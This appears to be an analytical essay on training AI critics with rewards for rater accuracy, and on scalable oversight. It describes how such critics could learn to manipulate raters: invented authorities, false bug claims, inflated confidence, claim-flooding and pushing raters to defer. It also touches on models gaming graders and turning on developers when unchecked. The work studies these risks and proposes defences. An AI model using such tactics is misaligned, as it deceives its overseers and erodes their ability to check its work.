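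Bowkis and colleagues argue that models probably learned to write well from feedback on writing, which people can judge fairly reliably. Models' skill at writing therefore gives little reason to expect, as people sometimes argue, that training on more and more checkable tasks will also make models good at fuzzy tasks where feedback is unreliable.

They call the task that developers can score the training proxy, and the one they care about the true task. Here the proxy is to lead raters to the labelled verdict, and the true task is to lead them to the right verdict when there is no label. Training on a proxy works only if three conditions hold:

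1. Doing well on the proxy reliably indicates doing well on the true task.
2. It continues to do so when the model moves from training to actual use.
3. The model's performance survives the same move.

The first condition would fail if a critic improved on labelled programs by learning which bugs people tend to insert. The second would fail if scores on labelled programs stopped predicting usefulness once a newer model was writing code with new kinds of faults. The third would fail if the critic became worse at reviewing the newer code.

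Bowkis and colleagues worry most about the first condition. They think developers can largely deal with the other two by continuing to train on data from actual use. This is less reassuring for a rater-accuracy reward, because the new data has no labels except where the truth comes out later. Barzdukas and colleagues also built a model that this kind of continued training did not fix. Training it on questions marked 2025 improved its answers to those questions, but it still did badly on questions marked 2026 and 2027. Further training on the 2026 questions did not improve its answers to the 2027 ones.

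To check the first condition, developers need either a theory that predicts how training generalises or a better way to evaluate the true task. Bowkis and colleagues suggest scalable oversight for the latter. But a critic trained on rater accuracy is itself a scalable oversight tool, so developers would be checking whether one helper's training transfers by relying on another helper whose training is just as uncertain to transfer.

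Canavan and colleagues tested how well methods for drawing out what a model knows, using easy labels or none, work on messier questions. They gave models right and wrong maths solutions and added to the prompt that a character agreed with one of the two, which lowered most methods' accuracy by more than ten percentage points. When they asked for the factual accuracy of statements by politicians and others, nearly every method sorted the statements by political leaning instead. When they mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer, every method assigned about the same confidence to the opinions as to the maths.

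These methods read verdicts from a model rather than training it to help anyone, so a critic might do better. But a critic could have the same difficulty, because "what people like the labeller agree with" may be a more prominent idea in the model than "what is true". *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that used no labels and reached 80% on a task where people were right only 60% of the time, as good as training on correct labels. But the method failed when the researchers defined a good poem as one that mentions the sun, since nothing in the model connected the two.

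### Combining generalisation with oversight

*Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, an essay Leike wrote while at OpenAI, argues for relying on this kind of transfer as little as possible. Using a model on tasks that nobody can evaluate requires what he calls a "leap of faith on generalization". He would rather avoid that leap because a very capable model should be able to tell when nobody can check its work, and that would be a natural time for it to turn against its developers.

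Some of the evidence fits his worry. Højmark and colleagues found that late versions of o3 changed their behaviour a great deal depending on what they believed their grader rewarded. Barzdukas and colleagues made a model that, after training on any three of six task types, refused the other three. A model with hidden aims might similarly use its training to learn which tasks developers can score.

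Leike proposes that people keep judging answers wherever assistance makes that possible. Developers would train their strongest model on these assisted verdicts to extend them to new cases. They would rely on generalisation only where oversight is unavailable, for instance when labels are very scarce or when judging an answer is no easier than producing it. Each method could also be used to check the other. A developer might train a model with human oversight, score it with a reward model that had generalised from human labels, and investigate cases where the two methods give different results.

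A critic trained on rater accuracy fits well into this plan because it can improve the verdicts from which the strongest model generalises. Its help would have to carry over only to questions that people can still judge with the critic. If the help doesn't carry over, a rater who can test a counterexample has some protection.

Leike also hopes that many different checks together would make lying very hard. A model's answers would have to agree with its own critiques, with its answers to the same question put differently, and with what researchers find inside the model. Suppose a false claim has a 30% chance of passing each of five checks. If the checks are independent, only about one false claim in 400 passes all five. But if 10% of false claims exploit a weakness that all five share, at least 10% get through, and a sixth check with the same weakness would do very little to help. Bowkis and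 colleagues expect a lot of this overlap, because AI systems that share training data and methods tend to make the same mistakes, as do the people who review them.

### Tests that could settle it

Researchers can learn a lot by treating known answers as unknown. Bowkis and colleagues suggest taking these answers from tasks that experts can judge and non-experts can't, as in sandwiching, or from research finished after the model's training cutoff. For example, a critic could help raters judge whether a proposed experiment would support its hypothesis, and the published result would supply the label. This second source covers some matters of judgement, which answer keys rarely do.

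The post *scalable oversight and weak to strong generalization* proposes that when a whole subject is reserved for testing, researchers may use any means except the hidden labels to do well on it, so that they can compare oversight and generalisation directly. Suppose raters judge legal answers correctly 60% of the time alone, 75% with a critic trained on legal labels, and 70% with a critic trained only on programming and medicine. Then two-thirds of the improvement, 10 points out of 15, has carried over to law. Telling 70% from 75% takes about 1,250 verdicts per critic.

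Researchers should look at the hidden labels only once, at the end. Wen and colleagues found that their agents exploited repeated scoring, and that limiting submissions prevented this only when the limit was very tight, around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work.

When questions have no answer key, a stronger judge's verdicts can be used instead. Ye and Benton did this for stories and research plans. Their stronger model's score for the same story typically varied by four or five points out of 100 between readings, which is small compared with the 39 points gained by training directly on its scores. To test a critic this way, researchers would train it with a weak judge on labelled subjects, then check whether it moved the weak judge's verdicts on research plans towards the strong judge's. However, this test only measures agreement with a better judge, so a trick that fooled both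 judges would count as a success.

In his talk, Leike suggests planted flaws as another source of labels for such questions. Even if nobody knows how good a research plan is, a deliberately damaged version is very probably worse. A critic could then earn a reward when the rater picks the undamaged plan. He warns that planted flaws are difficult to make similar to natural ones. Models trained to insert serious, hard-to-notice flaws might do this better than people.

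None of these tests by itself distinguishes a critic that shows raters the truth from one that predicts what the labeller will say. To tell them apart, researchers need cases where labellers were wrong and later evidence revealed the mistake, such as programs that passed expert review but turned out to have a serious bug. They would leave these programs out of training and check which verdict the critic leads raters to. If it keeps leading them to the experts' mistake, even though the same model can find the bug when asked to attack the program, its training has probably produced something closer to the human simulator.

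## Can a model earn the reward by manipulating raters towards the truth?

A rater-accuracy reward depends only on the verdict, so the assistant earns the same reward for any method that leads the rater to the correct one. Explaining the evidence is one such method, but it isn't always the most effective.

Program A wrongly opens files in directories such as /safedir_old. A critic could give the rater a path to try. It could also claim that three senior security engineers have already rejected the code, when nobody has. It could exaggerate and warn that an attacker can read every file on the server, or lie and say that the function deletes files. Each of these critiques earns a full point if the rater then fails the program.

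Some of these tactics would fail if raters checked the model's claims. A rater who runs the program and sees that it deletes nothing may well approve it, and the model then gets no reward for the lie. Lying earns more reward than telling the truth when the real fault is hard to explain and the false one is hard to test. Suppose a program fails only when two processes run in a certain order. If an accurate explanation convinces 60% of raters and a simple invented one convinces 90%, training will favour the invented one. Raters will reach the correct verdict more often, but the programmer who has to repair the code will look for the wrong bug.

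### Exaggeration that made people more accurate

In one experiment, rewarding accurate final answers did produce exaggeration. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, asked people questions with two possible answers, such as which art period a painting came from. People marked their answer and their confidence on a sliding scale, saw advice on the same scale, and could then move their marker. The advice, which stood in for an AI model's, was the average answer of earlier participants, and its confidence roughly matched its accuracy.

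After seeing the advice, people left their answers unchanged about half the time. Vodrahalli and colleagues trained a small model to predict when people would change their answers and by how much. They then used it to adjust the confidence shown with the advice, without changing the recommended answer. They chose the adjustment that gave people's predicted final answers the best logarithmic score, and it made the advice look much more certain than it was. In a new group of people in the UK, final accuracy was 5.2 points higher with the exaggerated confidence than with the original.

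Proper scoring rules don't prevent a critic from manipulating the rater towards the truth, because they reward the critic for the rater's final belief, not for what the critic says. Suppose a rater starts at 50% and always moves halfway towards the critic's stated confidence. A critic that is 70% sure must claim to be 90% sure to bring the rater to 70%. Under the Brier score, the critic scores −0.21 on average if it exaggerates this way, which is higher than the −0.22 it scores if it states its true confidence.

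Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mislead users, and they don't recommend it for practical use. They also treated people's habits as fixed. Raters who learned that the advice was exaggerated might discount it more, which would give the assistant an incentive to exaggerate further. In the US experiments, gains were larger on tasks where the advice was about 90% accurate than on tasks where it was 78% accurate. Exaggeration is riskier when the confidence is already wrong, and *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) argues that well-calibrated AI confidence is less common than researchers assume.

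The same technique can also be used for harm. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, studied tasks such as guessing from a short profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. People saw an AI model's prediction, along with scores showing how much each fact, such as age or occupation, had counted for or against it. Li and Yin trained a network to predict how people would respond to these scores, then searched for the scores most likely to produce a chosen decision.

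The search started from random numbers and never consulted the AI model, so the new explanations only had to support the model's prediction overall, not reflect its actual reasons. When Li and Yin used the method to improve people's decisions, people became more accurate on most tasks. When they used it to push people towards biased decisions, such as judging that men were high earners and women were not, people's decisions became less fair. People generally didn't notice anything odd about the explanations.

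### What is wrong with manipulation if the conclusion is true?

Philosophers who write about manipulation mostly agree that it can be wrong even when it benefits the person manipulated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) reviews several explanations. Claudia Mills writes that a manipulator treats reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers", so a bad reason will do if it works. Massimo Renzo argues that manipulation interferes with people's efforts to respond to the reasons they have. They may then do the wrong thing, or do the right thing for the wrong reason, as a rater does who fails program A because of three imaginary engineers.

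These accounts seem to require a manipulator with intentions, which a language model may not have. Michael Klenk's account requires less, because he thinks manipulation is a kind of negligence, in which someone influences others without caring whether the method reveals good reasons to them. This describes a developer who rewards correct verdicts and never checks how the assistant obtained them. The encyclopedia discusses a similar case, an algorithm that tries many versions of a website and keeps whichever changes users' behaviour most. One option it considers is to call the algorithm manipulative because its designer took too little care to prevent this.

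Other philosophers are more tolerant of manipulation. Sarah Buss points out that manipulated people still make their own choices, and argues that an autonomous person wouldn't always object to being manipulated, for instance in courtship. Shlomo Cohen counts many harmless influences as manipulation, such as calming someone's insecurities to make a conversation easier, and concludes that manipulation isn't even typically bad. Sophie Gibert holds that manipulation is wrong only when it violates some other right. Defenders of nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented, add that some influence is unavoidable. A surgeon has to mention either the survival rate or the death rate first, and a critic has to begin with something.

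The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers this last argument with an analogy. Passengers in a crowded subway carriage can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't entitle a man to deliberately bump a rival for a job out of the door. Similarly, a critic has to present its points in some order, but that doesn't justify choosing the order that best stops the rater from thinking.

On Gibert's view, the moral objection may be weak for paid raters who have agreed to read help that could mislead them. Manipulation is still a practical problem, because developers keep raters partly to notice when the assistant is wrong, and a rater who accepts invented authorities can't do that. The assistant's false claims lead raters to the correct verdict only because training used labels to reward it for that. On a question without a label, the same claims would persuade a rater of a wrong verdict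 just as well.

### When deferring beats checking

An assistant can also earn more reward by persuading raters not to check its work. Suppose it reaches the right conclusion with probability a. A rater who always defers to it is then right with probability a. A rater who checks catches a share c of the assistant's errors but wrongly overturns a share w of its correct conclusions, and is right with probability:

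a(1 − w) + (1 − a)c

Deferring gives better results when the correct conclusions lost by checking outnumber the errors caught:

a·w > (1 − a)·c

This is the same as a > c / (c + w). Suppose a careful rater catches half of the errors and overturns only 2% of the correct conclusions:

| Assistant's accuracy | Rater always defers | Rater checks |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 88.4% |
| 88% | 88% | 92.2% |
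| 96% | 96% | 96.1% |
| 99% | 99% | 97.5% |

When the assistant is about 96% accurate, the rater corrects as many errors as they introduce. In 1,000 answers from an assistant that is 99% accurate, the rater catches 5 of the 10 errors but overturns about 20 correct conclusions. As the assistant improves, there are fewer errors to catch and more correct conclusions to overturn, so checking can lower the score even if the rater is as careful as before.

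If a strong assistant explains its correct conclusions so well that raters stop overturning them, and raters still catch half its errors, their accuracy rises from 97.5% to 99.5%. If it instead persuades them to believe everything it says, their accuracy rises to 99%. Honest explanation earns more reward, but the half-point difference is hard to detect in noisy verdicts. Sounding authoritative may also be much easier to learn than explaining a difficult bug.

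The difference becomes important on an unfamiliar subject. If the assistant is right only 55% of the time there, raters who believe everything it says are also right 55% of the time. Raters who still catch half of its errors and overturn 2% of its correct conclusions are right 76% of the time. Raters who defer also have no protection if the assistant ever deliberately misleads them.

Developers can reduce the pressure towards deference by giving missed errors more weight. If accepting a wrong conclusion counts ten times as much as rejecting a right one, deferring gives better results only when the assistant is more than 99.6% accurate. This follows the earlier principle of paying an adviser a share of what the client values. If deferring is best, the developer can use the assistant's verdict directly, which saves the rater's time and avoids training the assistant to seem trustworthy.

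### An AI fact-checker and its human raters

*Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, shows how these trade-offs work with real raters. High-quality human raters labelled 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to users as accurate or inaccurate. An AI fact-checker broke each sentence into claims, searched the web and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of runs that gave that verdict as its confidence.

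The AI was right 87.7% of the time. People working alone were right 75.1% of the time, and taking the majority verdict on each sentence raised this to 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the majority verdict of unassisted people. Using people's verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%. This rose to 91.3% when people also saw search results and quotations that the AI had found, but not its reasoning or verdict.

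The researchers tried nine kinds of assistance. On the 280 difficult sentences, only search results with selected quotations clearly raised people's average accuracy. When the AI was right, this evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the AI was wrong, accuracy was 61.5% without the evidence and 64.0% with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

Showing more of the AI's work helped people more when the AI was right and hurt them more when it was wrong. People who saw the evidence, the reasoning and the verdict were right 86% of the time when the AI was right, but they did worse than unassisted people when it was wrong. Showing the verdict with a confidence score also caused over-reliance. Bridgers (2024), one of the study's lead researchers, explains in the talk *Scalable Oversight* that an improvement in average accuracy can hide this kind of harm.

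People who saw only the evidence disagreed with the AI on 20.7% of the sentences it got right and 64% of those it got wrong. By the formula above, deferring to the AI would have been better if it had been right more than about 76% of the time. It was right on only 60.5% of these sentences, so people's verdicts were more accurate than the AI's. On the other 1,638 sentences, the AI was right about 92% of the time. People probably overturned fewer correct verdicts on those easier sentences, but on the full set, assisted people did not outperform the AI alone.

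The evidence stopped helping as people gained experience. In a later round, the same pool of raters got 82.7% of the full set right without help. On the difficult sentences, evidence no longer made a clear difference, and showing raters the AI's full output with its confidence made them less accurate than giving them no help. Previous participants could also join the experiment that produced the 91.3% figure, so practice may explain some of its advantage over the earlier 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to report the results, which probably makes both figures slightly too high.

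Raters over-relied on a fact-checking assistant that was not trained on their verdicts or rewarded for persuading anyone. Training an assistant on those verdicts could make the over-reliance worse.

### Research that confirms the AI's answer

Raters with time to investigate may still not check the way developers hope. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies with questions about law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. The AI's answers were right 75% of the time in both studies.

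In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each, talked to GPT-3.5 about them, and could then change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the model's answers. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, which had no clear effect on overall accuracy. This half did better on the questions the model got wrong, but that comparison was not planned in advance, so it needs repeating.

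The second study gave 106 freelancers more time. For each of 48 questions, they stated their confidence, read GPT-4's answer and argument, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI tools. Half also received GPT-4's suggestions of what to look up. This half was right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the other half. Both groups overturned about as many of GPT-4's correct answers as incorrect ones.

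People became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research even when it was wrong, although their confidence rose less than when it was right. The same happened in a later group paid an extra $15 for each right answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and trust information that supports one's existing beliefs. People may have found support for one of the model's claims and taken it as support for the model's conclusion.

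Another explanation is that online sources are misleading on the questions GPT-4 got wrong. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a large group to investigate the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answers. Only ten people did this. They averaged 73%, but two scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the main study, and two others scored 50% and 58%.

Recchia and colleagues argue that researchers should compare any method of helping raters with a baseline in which raters just defer to the model. They also reanalysed Bowman and colleagues' results on exam questions, where people with a model had outperformed both the model and people alone. People who exchanged more than one round of messages with the model were less likely to be right. This suggests that people succeeded partly by answering familiar questions themselves and deferring to the model on the rest. But people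 may have talked longer about harder questions, which would produce the same pattern.

### Persuasion by sheer number of claims

Current models are very good at persuading people who don't check their claims. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader in text conversations about British policy. The most persuasive humans were 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and researched them in advance. They moved people's opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI moved them by 4.6 points more. In a separate test, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with an unrelated conversation, talking to an AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

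The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it gives. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted it to the debaters' typical message length and writing speed, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had extra coaching. Across groups of people and models, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well. People were also poor at detecting falsehoods, since the share of a persuader's claims that were false had a correlation of only 0.05 with people's impression that the persuader had lied.

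An assistant rewarded when raters reach the correct verdict could therefore learn to list many claims, some of them false, as long as the conclusion was right. The effect faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but this offers little protection when raters give their verdict straight away.

The experiment probably makes people look more gullible than they would be as raters. Its policy questions had no correct answer that people could be paid for reaching. A programmer who reads 37 claims about a program can also run it to test them. The experiment is most like rating when raters lack the time or knowledge to test any of the claims, which is also when developers most want to help them.

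A word limit is an obvious precaution, but Hackenburg and colleagues changed message length and speed together, so it's unclear how much a limit alone would achieve. A strict limit could also leave too little room to explain a real fault, as with the critics trained to win debates.

### Hiding the verdict and checking the evidence

DeepMind's results suggest giving raters the evidence without the assistant's conclusion. On sentences the AI had judged correctly, however, people were right less often with only the evidence than with the AI's full reasoning and verdict. That loss of accuracy may be worth accepting for a developer who wants an independent check.

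The protection could weaken once training rewards the assistant for raters' verdicts. An assistant that thinks a sentence is false could show three quotations against it and none in its favour. Raters would soon learn that such a selection reveals the assistant's verdict. The developer could require the best quotation on each side, but two-sided help can have its own problems. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, people who saw full cases for both verdicts did not over-rely on the AI, but they did no better than people without help. The researchers suspect that participants ignored much of the text, which was twice as long as in any other version.

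Another rule is to let the assistant show only what a program can verify. DeepMind's system guaranteed that each quotation appeared on the cited web page. For code, a program could run the critic's proposed input and discard the critique if nothing goes wrong. In the example of program A, the path to /safedir_old/passwords.txt would pass this test, while the invented engineers and the story about deleted files would never reach the rater.

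Under this rule, the critic can still mislead raters by choosing what to show them, and a genuine quotation may come from an unreliable page. The rule also excludes some honest help. For example, no single input reliably exposes a bug that depends on the order in which two processes run, so the critic would need to explain it in words. The critic also can't prove that a program is correct with a short list of inputs, even though one input can prove that it is faulty. A program could verify very little of what matters in a research plan.

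### Testing raters with wrong help

A developer can test whether raters still catch errors by giving them some deliberately wrong help, which measures c directly. This is especially useful with strong assistants because their natural errors are rare. A thousand answers from an assistant that is 99% accurate contain about ten errors. If raters catch five of them, the 95% interval for c runs from roughly 20% to 80%. If they catch 50 of 100 planted errors, it narrows to about 40% to 60%.

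Planted errors are useful only if they resemble real ones. A model told to argue for a wrong answer may be more or less convincing than when it makes a real mistake. Raters who expect planted errors might also become more suspicious. The developer should therefore keep planted errors rare and measure w on ordinary items too, since a rater who distrusts everything would catch every planted error.

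Tests like this could also identify which kinds of critique deserve trust. The developer would take a critique that led raters to a right verdict, have another model write one in the same style for a wrong verdict, and show the two to different raters. Suppose 95% of raters fail program A after reading the counterexample, but only 10% fail the repaired program B after reading a similar one, because the rest try the path and see the function reject it. If citing the invented engineers persuades 90% of raters in both cases, the engineers' apparent authority provides no information about which program is faulty.

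A reward could subtract the second percentage from the first, which would give the counterexample 85 points and the engineers none. Nobody seems to have trained an assistant this way on human verdicts, and doing so would require at least twice as many verdicts. The misleading provers described earlier put similar pressure on a model verifier.

### Asking raters for their reasons

The developer could also ask raters to explain their verdicts and reward the assistant only if both the verdict and the reason are right. This is easiest with planted bugs, because whoever planted the bug has already described it. The critic would then get no reward if a rater failed program A because "it deletes files".

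Raters can repeat a correct reason without understanding it, however. A stricter test is to give them a new program with the same kind of fault and no critique. The four critiques of program A might fare as follows:

| Critique | Right verdict on A | Right reason | Likely to catch the same fault elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a path to try | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Invents three engineers | Yes | No | No |
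| Says that an attacker can read every file | Yes | Partly | Perhaps |
| Says that the function deletes files | Yes | No | No |

Both tests need more than a label of "correct" or "incorrect". A marker has to decide whether the rater's reason matches the recorded fault, and a lenient marker would bring back some of the problems of an approval reward. It's also harder to say what counts as a good reason for passing a program, since the rater may have looked carefully and found nothing. The second test takes extra time and could penalise a critic for a rater's poor memory.

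These demands make the tests impractical to run at every training step, but a developer could run them on a small sample and compare the results with ordinary rater accuracy as training goes on. If raters reach more correct verdicts but fewer can say what is wrong with a faulty program, the assistant is probably gaining their trust without improving their understanding.
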